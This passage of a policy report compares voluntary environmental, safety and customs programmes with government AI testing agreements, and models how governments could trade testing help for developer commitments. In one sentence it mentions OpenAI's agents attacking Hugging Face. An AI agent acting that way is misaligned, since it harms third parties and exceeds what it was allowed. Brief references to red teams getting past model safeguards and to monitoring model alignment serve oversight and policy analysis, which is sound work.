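Measuring reductions from 1988 makes the programme look more effective than it was, because a company that had cut its releases by a third by 1990 met the first target before the programme existed. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a chapter in a National Academies book, argues that people have tended to overstate what such programmes achieve, and treats the choice of baseline as a basic question for any evaluation.

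Researchers also disagreed about who counted as a participant. A company could pledge for the whole firm while only some of its factories acted on the pledge. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) therefore studied individual factories whose parent companies had joined. Within a company, the more polluting factories were more likely to take part. Their emissions fell, but the study found that participation had not caused the fall. This design would miss any effect that a pledge had on all of a company's factories at once. Bi and Khanna (2012), who also studied individual factories, describe the earlier company-level evidence as mixed. So 33/50 may have reduced releases, but the estimated effect depends heavily on how a study defines a participant.

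### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, created the Responsible Care code in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the public mostly didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

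Members hoped for a better reputation, but non-members could share in any improvement in the industry's image. Nash, writing about trade association codes in general, notes that firms that don't join can also benefit from activities such as lobbying.

All members of the association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so by 2000.

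King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. Members were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other firms. They were also dirtier than expected, so in this case selection made members look worse.

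Their first analysis found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The second compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between firms, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. But few firms joined or left after 1990, so the second analysis was based on few changes in membership. The safest reading is that members did not improve faster than non-members.

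The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions nevertheless fell by almost half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large cut since joining. Non-members cut emissions faster after 1990 than before, while members kept cutting at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn campaigners' and officials' attention to companies outside it.

In 2005, the association made outside certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so that study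 could easily have missed a modest improvement.

The association, now the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions intensity by 39% since 2017. The publication doesn't compare members with non-members, so readers can't tell how much of the cut would have happened without the code.

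### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, set up a management system and plan how to correct problems. This initially costs between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, and the facility must then pass an annual audit. A facility with a poor environmental record can be certified, and it doesn't have to show better results to stay certified.

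In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash describe voluntary environmental programmes such as ISO 14001 as "green clubs", whose members pay to meet a standard and in return share a good reputation that non-members can't claim. One state official they interviewed called ISO 14001 the "gold standard" among such programmes, but said that very few regulators would give certified facilities an automatic pass.

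They studied 3,709 US facilities, of which 151 had certification by the end of 2001, and measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each spent in breach of air pollution rules. The simple comparison shows very little. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. (The study also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, which doesn't fit with both figures, so even this small gap is uncertain.)

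Potoski and Prakash then modelled which facilities joined. Those with middling compliance records were the most likely to join, with a predicted chance of about 1.8%, compared with 1% for facilities that were always or never in compliance. Facilities that received more government inspections were also more likely to join. After adjusting for these differences in who joined, they estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year.

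This effect is much larger than the simple comparison suggests. It implies that without certification, these facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time, considerably more often than the rest. That could be true if facilities with problems sought certification to fix them, but nobody observed that rate. The estimate is also imprecise, and given its standard error, the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 percentage points.

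The adjustment assumes that a facility's emissions influence whether it joins but don't otherwise affect compliance. Potoski and Prakash defend this by noting that air pollution rules mostly govern equipment and reporting, rather than how much a facility emits. But a plant with high emissions may have more equipment to maintain and more reports to file. They report that their results hold without this assumption, although the model then relies on a statistical assumption about unmeasured differences between facilities. They also had no data on which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined.

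Prakash and Potoski conclude in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006) that members also pollute less on average. Together, these findings are the best evidence from these programmes that volunteering can change behaviour.

### Programmes that reward firms with fewer inspections

Two US government programmes offer a benefit clearly exclusive to members. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, set up its Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982 to recognise worksites with exemplary safety. Members are exempt from the agency's programmed inspections. More than 2,200 worksites with over 800,000 workers had joined by 2009, according to EHS Today.

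OSHA's main evidence that its Voluntary Protection Programs worked was that members' injury rates were on average 50% below those of their industries, according to Safety+Health's *GAO report prompts OSHA to evaluate its Voluntary Protection Programs*. But the programmes look for exemplary worksites, so their members would have low injury rates even if joining did nothing for them. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, the research arm of Congress, found that the only study of the programmes' effectiveness was unreliable because of its design and low response rates.

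Some worksites in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program did not have exemplary safety records. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Voluntary Workplace Safety Program Needs Oversight, Says Study* (2009) reports that 12% of worksites had injury or illness rates above their industry's, and that one stayed in the programme after three deaths in five years. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) reports that 13% had above-average rates or safety violations. Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient* notes that OSHA's policy allowed sites with above-average rates to remain for up to six years. The injury data were also unreliable. ISHN's *OSHA doesn't have sufficient control over VPP program* reports that, in a sample the auditors chose by judgement, 60% of the reported rates differed from the source documents by more than half. OSHA replied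 that most sites had exemplary systems.

The customs scheme C-TPAT (Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism) began in November 2001. Importers, carriers and other firms that meet minimum security standards get fewer cargo examinations and faster lanes at the border. Customs specialists check members' security practices and place each member in one of three tiers, with greater benefits for firms that exceed the standards. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) counts almost 11,000 members, and according to the programme, members brought in over 51% of US imports by value in the 2023 fiscal year.

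Customs recorded roughly 215,000 security incidents from 2020 to 2024, mostly seizures of drugs and counterfeit goods, and about 1% involved members. Members handle half of all imports, but their small share of incidents is a poor measure of the programme's effect. Express parcel services accounted for 81% of the incidents, and leaving those out could raise the members' share to about 5%. The count also omits incidents that field offices found or members reported themselves. Customs officers open members' cargo less often, so they have fewer chances to find anything in it.

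The customs agency could expel members but did so inconsistently. Its guidance required a full analysis of every incident involving a member, but staff carried out 35 for an estimated 2,200 incidents. One air carrier had its first incident in September 2021 and was involved in 37 more before the agency suspended it two years later. The carrier rejoined in April 2024 and was involved in another 76 incidents by the end of that September.

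*Cargo Security*, an earlier GAO report, found that customs had also reduced its scrutiny of some new members before verifying that they had taken the security measures they described. In 2017 GAO reported that data problems prevented the agency from determining to what extent members were receiving their benefits. C-TPAT still has no measure of whether it makes cargo safer, and without one, researchers would struggle to apply the study designs they used on factories.

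### Which features went with improvement

| Programme | Exclusive benefit | Who checks | Expulsion | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Awards and publicity | Companies report releases under a separate law | No penalty for missing targets | Disputed |
| Responsible Care, to 2004 | Weak; non-members share the industry's reputation | Members themselves | Possible; none by 2000 | No faster improvement than non-members |
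| Responsible Care, from 2005 | As before | Outside certifiers | Unclear | No detectable effect on emissions or accidents |
| ISO 14001 | A recognised certificate | Outside auditors, every year | No separate penalty | 7.7 points less time in breach of air rules |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | Exemption from programmed inspections | OSHA | Possible, but slow | No reliable estimate |
| C-TPAT | Fewer cargo examinations | Customs specialists | Used inconsistently | No outcome measure |

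Exclusive benefits help to recruit firms, but they don't ensure that firms improve. C-TPAT offers the more tangible benefit of the two government inspection schemes and has far more members, but nobody can show that it works. A valuable benefit may even make a programme worse if firms join for it and the agency doesn't check them.

Outside checks look more important, although the evidence conflicts. Auditors examine ISO 14001 facilities every year, and Potoski and Prakash think this discourages members from neglecting the standard. Responsible Care also adopted outside certification, but researchers found no effect. ISO 14001 certification may have worked better because outsiders recognised it, or the adjustment for selection in the ISO 14001 study may have exaggerated its effect.

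None of these studies isolates the effect of expulsion. The best example of a real sanction comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that assesses American nuclear plants. According to King and Lenox, it has twice shown its assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They cite Joseph Rees, who found that the institute was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But Rees's work was a detailed case study with no comparison group, and the nuclear industry had few firms and little competition.

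The effect of a regulatory threat is hardest to measure because the threat affects everyone. If firms clean up because they fear a new law, non-members will improve along with members, and comparing the two won't show the threat's effect. Such fear could partly explain why chemical companies outside Responsible Care improved so quickly after 1990. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King names impartial evaluation, along with pressure from campaign groups or a threat of regulation, as features of effective programmes. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that ISO 14001 would still work if mandatory rules were weaker.

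### Why the comparison with AI testing is weak

A study like the one on ISO 14001 would be impossible with AI developers. CAISI has five known signatories, and the other developers are too few and too different to make a good comparison group. If the ISO 14001 study had covered five certified facilities instead of 151, its margin of error would have been about five and a half times as wide, and certification would have had to reduce time out of compliance by roughly 37 points for the effect to be distinguishable from chance.

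AI also lacks an agreed measure of performance. American factories must report their toxic releases whether or not they join a programme, so researchers could compare members with non-members. UK AISI's closest equivalent is the time its testers need to get past a model's safeguards, but it has the best access to models from developers that cooperate. Signatories could therefore look worse because the institute examines them more closely. King and Lenox had a similar worry, that Responsible Care members might look more polluting because they reported more carefully. The testing agreements also call for access to models, whereas 33/50 called for specific cuts in toxic releases, so a developer can fulfil its agreement without making anything safer.

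The largest difference is that OSHA can inspect a workplace and customs can open a container whether or not the firm has joined a programme, while CAISI and UK AISI have no power to inspect an unreleased model. OSHA and customs can therefore reward members with fewer inspections.

Expulsion would be a weaker threat in AI testing than in OSHA's programme. When OSHA removes a worksite, the site loses its inspection exemption and the agency can inspect it more. If UK AISI stopped testing a developer's closed models, it would learn less about them, and the developer could still release them. The threat would be least believable against the developers with the most capable models, because governments most want to test those models.

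## Whether access could be made conditional on further commitments

UK AISI and CAISI could try to bargain with their tests and the help that comes with them, even though they have no inspections to waive. They could test only the models of developers that accept further commitments, or reserve their best help for those developers. The commitments might include publishing the test results or fixing serious flaws before release. Neither institute appears to have tried this.

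### When a developer would sign

A developer that signs an agreement gets some exclusive benefits, worth b to it. It also avoids a penalty, p, that it would suffer by standing out as a holdout, such as bad press or pressure from officials. Testing costs it c in staff time, computing and risk, and any added commitment costs it k. It signs if

b + p ≥ c + k

An agreement with no added commitment gives the developer a surplus of b + p − c, which is also the largest k it will accept. Help that the developer could buy from private evaluators adds nothing to b, so governments have less room to add conditions when good substitutes are available.

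Suppose, using invented numbers, that firms A, B and C would gain surpluses of 10, 6 and 1 from signing. Access to a firm's model is worth 5 to the government, and the added commitment is worth 3 more. If the government asks only for access, all three firms sign and it gets 15. If it also requires the commitment, which reduces each firm's surplus by 4, A and B still sign but C does not. The government then gets 8 each from A and B, or 16 in total.

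The condition gains the government only one unit, because the two commitments are worth 6 in total and C, which leaves, was worth 5. Suppose the government is certain that A will stay but thinks B will stay with probability q. It can then expect 8 + 8q with the condition and 15 without it, so it should impose the condition only if q is above seven-eighths. It would find it hard to be that sure, because B has every reason to play down how much it wants the tests.

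B's surplus may also depend on what C does. If 3 of B's 6 units come from not wanting to be the only holdout, B's surplus could fall to 3 once C leaves. That is less than the cost of the commitment, so B would leave too. The government would then have only the 8 it gets from A, about half of what it had before it asked for the commitment.

### Offering two tiers

The government could avoid losing C by keeping a basic tier with no added commitment and reserving an upper tier for firms that accept one. If A and B choose the upper tier and C the basic one, the government gets 16 plus 5, or 21. But A and B may choose the basic tier too. They will accept the commitment, a burden of 4, only if the upper tier gives them at least 4 more benefit than the basic tier.

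If the government created the upper tier by removing something that all three firms now receive, C would lose it too, and C has only 1 unit to spare. The government would have to find a benefit that A and B value at 4 or more and C values at 1 or less. It could instead add something new to the upper tier, which would leave C no worse off. If C also valued the new benefit at 4 or more, it would accept the commitment too, and the government would get 24. But new benefits require money and staff, and CAISI in particular has little of either.

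The results also depend on which firm is riskiest. If it is C, access to its model might be worth 8 to the government instead of 5.

| Government's policy | Who takes part | Total if access to C is worth 5 | Total if access to C is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | A, B and C | 15 | 18 |
| Commitment required of every firm | A and B | 16 | 16 |
| Two tiers | A and B in the upper tier, C in the basic tier | 21 | 24 |

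Requiring every firm to commit works better than asking for nothing when access to C is worth 5, but worse when it is worth more than 6.

The firm with the smallest surplus could easily be the riskiest. A careless developer gains little from learning about flaws it doesn't intend to fix, and may fear a bad result more than its rivals do. But a small surplus can also mean that a firm's models are too weak for it to learn much from the tests, in which case the government would lose little by driving it away. A government therefore needs to know why a firm is holding out before it sets conditions.

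### Why refusing to test is a weak threat

If C rejects the commitment and the government refuses to test its model, C loses 1 and the government loses 5. The government would then be better off testing the model anyway, and C can predict this.

A government might still refuse to excuse C from the commitment, to protect its other agreements. If it excused C, A and B could reasonably ask to be excused too, and the government could lose the 3 it gets from each of them. By refusing, it would then protect 6 and lose 5. If C is the riskiest firm and access to it is worth 8, the government would lose more by refusing than it would protect.

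Britain's behaviour in 2026 suggests that its government wants access at least as much as developers want tests. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *Reports*. After the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI, British officials spent weeks trying to keep that access. In a speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said the effort had run from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland to the United Nations in New York. Developers who saw this would probably not believe a British threat to refuse to test a model.

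At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered companies UK AISI's expertise to help with independent evaluation of their models, and asked them to be transparent and responsible. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* does not describe the offer as conditional on how companies respond to that request. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. These offers may be good policy, but they give away much of what a government could bargain with, and the extra work will leave the institute's staff with less time for each developer.

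A two-tier scheme suffers less from this problem, because a government that refuses a firm the upper tier can still test the firm's model in the basic one. The practical question is what governments could offer in the upper tier.

### Early access to other companies' models

Under Executive Order 14409, the government has a say in which trusted partners receive a covered frontier model before its wider release. These partners may be the developer's only customers for the model until the general launch, so a longer list can bring in more revenue. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that Anthropic expanded its early release of Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on the day of the order. The government could approve an expansion like this only for developers that had accepted further commitments.

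The government could also put conditions on the companies that want to receive models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a place in the programme as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America. Some of the companies that want a place also develop models. Amazon was the trusted partner whose report on Fable 5 reached the White House in June, and it has no known testing agreement with CAISI. Officials could require Amazon to submit its own unreleased models for testing as a condition of receiving its rivals'.

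Private evaluators cannot offer a holdout comparable early access to models, and the government could withhold it without losing its own access. But early access is meant to let organisations repair their systems before attackers have equally capable models. Many other organisations depend on Amazon's computing services, so keeping a model from Amazon could leave all of them less secure. A threat to exclude a small software company would be more believable but would achieve less.

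Making access conditional on further commitments would require rules, and the government has published none. In July CNBC reported, in a story republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials had begun to decide which companies could have the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided this themselves, through their Project Glasswing and Daybreak programmes. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases.

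Writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October, Mingyan Liu proposed that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish "function-based" criteria for trusted partners. She also wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors of the standards for evaluating models. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu thinks the extra time this step would take is manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Pentagon, secure facilities and technical staff.

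Liu's criteria would apply to organisations that receive models, and she does not propose using them to extract commitments from developers. They could still be used that way if one criterion required any partner that trains frontier models to submit those models for testing. Amazon would then know what it had to do, and its competitors could see whether officials had made an exception for it.

Without published criteria, officials can favour whom they like. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The article cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as evidence that the danger is real. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning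 Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. Nobody has shown that the administration has done anything like this, but it would be hard to detect if the criteria were secret.

Even if the government published its criteria, officials could apply a vague standard strictly to one company and loosely to another. A company denied access would also need written reasons and a way to appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that agencies approving drugs, vehicles and environmental permits use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can examine. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise in which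 the government would keep its cyber benchmarks classified but publish a threshold of computing or capability, so that developers would know whether a review applied to them.

Leading developers might also help write conditions that suit them. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order has the agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and names no other outside group. The article argues that the largest firms could use their position as official partners to entrench themselves and keep competitors out. In the example, A and B might even lobby for a commitment that cost them 4 if it drove C out of a market worth more than that to them.

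Commitments with a large fixed cost carry the greatest risk of shutting out smaller developers. A promise to set aside staff and computing for government testers, like the one Anthropic made in June, is a minor expense for a company of its size but could be unaffordable for a start-up. Scaling the commitment to the developer's size or its model's capability would reduce the problem, as would letting smaller developers comment on the rules before they take effect.

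### Priority for testers' time

Governments already have to ration a benefit that is valuable to developers, the time of people who are good at attacking models. UK AISI could offer every developer a short test and reserve the longer joint projects, which OpenAI and Anthropic found more useful, for those that accept further commitments.

The tiers could also differ in how much the testers see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers and evaluators agree on common terms for levels of access. With "black-box" access, testers can only send requests to the model and read its answers. With "white-box" access, they can also examine its internal workings, and "grey-box" access falls between the two. A basic tier might consist of black-box tests lasting a few days. In the upper tier, testers might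 see details of the safeguards, as UK AISI did with OpenAI in 2025, and spend months helping to repair them.

Deeper access exposes more of a developer's secrets, but it also makes the testers' help valuable. A developer that already wants the help might therefore agree to white-box access with little persuasion. A smaller firm with nobody free to work alongside the testers would lose little by staying in the basic tier. This is close to the benefit the example requires, one that A and B value much more than C does.

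Rewarding cooperative firms with testers' time can conflict with testing the most dangerous models. Suppose an institute has 12 months of testers' time. Long projects with cooperative firms A and B take five months each, and a short test of firm C's model takes two. If C's model turns out to be the riskiest and also needs a long project, the institute is three months short. It could give B only a short test, but B would then have good reason to drop its commitment, because it would no longer receive the benefit offered in return.

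An institute would probably have to reserve some of its time outside the scheme for emergencies. More money would make this easier, since an institute with twice the staff could serve both its committed partners and the riskiest newcomer. But if the institute grew large enough to give every developer a long project, developers would have no reason to accept a commitment in exchange for priority.

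### A duty to publish or repair

Publication could be one of the easier commitments for a developer to make. A company in the upper tier could agree in advance that the institute would publish a summary of its findings on launch day, whatever they were. A developer with good results would lose very little, and publication might make those results more convincing to customers.

A developer that expected a bad result would be less willing to agree. If A and B accepted the duty and C refused, customers might conclude that C had something to hide, which would add to C's penalty for standing out. C might then accept, unless its results were terrible. But this depends on customers noticing the refusal, and corporate security teams are more likely to notice than the general public. The published summary would also have to leave out anything that could help an attacker, and sometimes wait until the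 developer had fixed the flaw.

A duty to repair flaws is harder to write. UK AISI's red team has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a promise to fix every flaw before release would stop all releases. A narrower promise might cover only flaws that the institute rates as severe, and let the developer either fix them or explain in writing why it is releasing the model anyway. The developer could also promise to give the institute a working copy of the final version, with enough time for a second test. That would have helped with GPT-5.5, whose repaired safeguards UK AISI could not verify.

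A repair duty might also make a developer want testers to find fewer flaws, which it could arrange by submitting its model late or limiting their access. The commitment would therefore have to specify when the developer submits the model and which version. Even then, a firm whose model had many flaws would face a higher k than a firm whose model had few, so the firms that most needed repairs would be the most likely to refuse.

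*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when public and company assessments of a model differ. Ministers have so far responded with requests. In October, Narayan told developers that they should not release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). A repair commitment would turn part of that request into something a company had agreed to, but the company would still judge its own risks unless the institute had a say.

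The government would also need a way to respond when developers break their promises. The customs agency let an air carrier rejoin C-TPAT after dozens of incidents, which suggests that officials are reluctant to expel members. They might find it easier to move a developer down to the basic tier, since the government would still see its models and could restore the extra help once the developer had done what it promised.

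### Commitments obtained without withholding tests

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 shows that a government can get commitments from developers without making tests conditional on them. Executives of six companies signed a two-page text that President Trump then published on social media.

The accord describes four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to prevent the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An external auditor or evaluator is also to assess the controls. An independent board committee is to receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes what they find. The last three layers are close to a duty to repair, except that no government tester decides whether a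 repair is adequate.

The accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Signing was probably easy because they will help write the standards they have promised to meet and will choose their own auditors. Several signatories had already said they would invite outside evaluators.

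In the example, an undemanding promise can be worth more to a government than a demanding one. Suppose the government asks for a commitment that costs each firm 1 and is worth 1 to the government, instead of the one that costs each firm 4. All three firms accept, though C only just does, and the government gets 18. That is more than the 16 it gets from the demanding commitment, which C refuses, but less than the 21 from two tiers. If companies treat the promise as a publicity exercise, its value falls to zero and the government gets only 15.

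The accord and the testing agreements don't attract exactly the same firms, so a government that had required both might have lost Meta's promises or Microsoft's tests. It is unclear why the six companies signed the accord. They may have valued an appearance with the president, feared being the only company absent, or hoped to make legislation seem unnecessary. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, so the signatories could not have been certain of avoiding legislation.

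The accord is also too recent to show whether companies keep such promises. The government could make the promises easier to check by offering CAISI's testers as one of the approved external evaluators. A company that chose CAISI would not have to pay a private evaluator, and CAISI would see the company's internal controls. Staffing would be difficult, since auditing controls at six companies is a different job from testing models.

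### Withholding permission to release

The US government can interfere with a model's release, which is a far stronger threat than refusing to test it. It took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026, and Anthropic offered its further commitments to government testers while trying to return the models to the market. This is the closest any government has come to conditional access in practice, but Anthropic was trying to regain access to its customers rather than to government testing.

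The Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that the government's review programme is therefore voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, likewise argues that the supposedly voluntary order created a system of preapproval. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied with the request to limit GPT-5.6 but said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default. OpenAI probably would not have added this if it had freely decided that the review was worth having.

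In the example, suppose C faced no penalty for refusing, and officials can now impose one of 3. C's surplus rises from 1 to 4, so it accepts the expensive commitment, and the government gets 24 from the three firms. This matches the best two-tier scheme without new benefits, but C is worse off than if the government had never offered tests. If a government adds penalties instead of benefits, it no longer needs the firm to expect a gain, and can make it accept almost anything, including demands that have nothing to do with safety.

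The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release, and points to the administration's order against "woke AI". Just Security compares the testing agreements to the administration's Compact for Higher Education, which offered universities privileged access to federal funding if they accepted new obligations on a wide range of issues. The compact was also formally voluntary, but it was backed by explicit and implicit threats over grants and visas.

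Conditional access to testing would be easier to defend if the government kept it separate from export controls and procurement, and if refusing meant losing only the extra help. The commitments would have to concern the safety of the model. The Center for American Progress accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to attach mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

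The legal basis for going further is weak. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing system that lacked plausible backing from a statute, and the executive order invokes none. The export rules that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic are also a doubtful legal basis. If the government relied for years on threats to use such powers, a developer might challenge one in court and win. The government's other agreements might then weaken if companies had signed them partly out of fear.

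### Compulsory testing in Britain

Britain could avoid bargaining by passing a law that requires developers to submit their models. The idea predates the incidents of 2026. In May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the voluntary approach was failing to provide adequate assurance that AI systems were safe and that new statutory powers should replace it.

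Ministers defended the voluntary system in the summer of 2026 but declined to rule out a law. Narayan told Reuters in August that if regulation seemed likely to help, "of course, we will look at it". IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that he also said Britain was the only country apart from the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. If that is right, a law would add few models to those the government can already access, and its main value would be to stop developers from withdrawing.

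Pressure from Parliament grew after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In a letter of 4 September, the chair of the science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to a different committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Tech.eu's account of the measures he announced includes stronger protection for hospitals and utilities and plans for handling incidents with AI agents, but no duty to submit models for testing.

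The business committee went much further in November. Its report lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator separate from UK AISI. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent verification of companies' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or prohibit a release. UK AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

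Keeping the regulator separate should help preserve what developers like about UK AISI. OpenAI showed the institute its internal policies and unfinished safeguards in 2025, and it might have been more careful with an office that could block its launch. But the separation would only reassure developers if they knew which findings the institute had to pass on. If the institute handed everything to the regulator, developers would treat the two as one body.

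The law would also have to define what it covers. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) asks whether a duty would apply only to the underlying model or also to an agent with tools, passwords and network access. A model that is harmless as a chatbot could do serious damage as an agent, so a law that covered only the model might miss the greater danger, but extending it to every agent would bring in thousands of businesses that have never trained a model.

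Most of the strongest models come from companies in the United States and China, which the committee acknowledges are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers. A developer that thought the British market wasn't worth the burden of the test could release its model everywhere else. The law would do almost nothing to restrain a developer that published its weights, since anyone in Britain could download them from abroad.

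American developers could also face conflicting instructions. In September the White House wanted models to go to American testers first, so a British deadline might have forced a company to defy one of the two governments. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, notes that outsiders do not know whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Until this is known, British ministers cannot be sure that a company would be free to obey their law.

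Some developers favour mandatory testing. An OpenAI executive told Politico, in a remark quoted by Just Security, that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations in Washington. Amodei's proposals for legislation in November included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, already pay for tests, so a law would impose the same cost on rivals that don't. They may also believe that testing should not depend on each company's goodwill. Legislators can accept their support whatever the motive, as long as they check that the rules would not be needlessly expensive for smaller firms.

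Developers would probably cooperate less generously if the law compelled them to give access. A law can require a developer to hand over a model but cannot easily make its engineers meet the testers every week or build special versions for them. Suppose compelled access is worth only 3 per firm to the government, because developers do the minimum. The government would get 9 from A, B and C, compared with 15 from the voluntary scheme. Replacing the voluntary agreements with a law could therefore leave the government knowing less, even though no firm could refuse.

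A law would work better as a minimum requirement beneath the voluntary agreements. Developers that wanted closer cooperation could still sign up for it, and the government would no longer lose access to a model by withholding the extra help. A minister could then credibly threaten to withhold that help from C, because the law would guarantee at least a basic test of C's model. This would give Britain roughly the leverage that OSHA and the customs agency already have.

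Even with such a law, the government could not responsibly withhold everything. If UK AISI found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would have to tell the developer, even one that had accepted no commitments. The benefits the government could reserve for the upper tier are months of joint work, specialist advice on repairs and first place in the queue for a second test.
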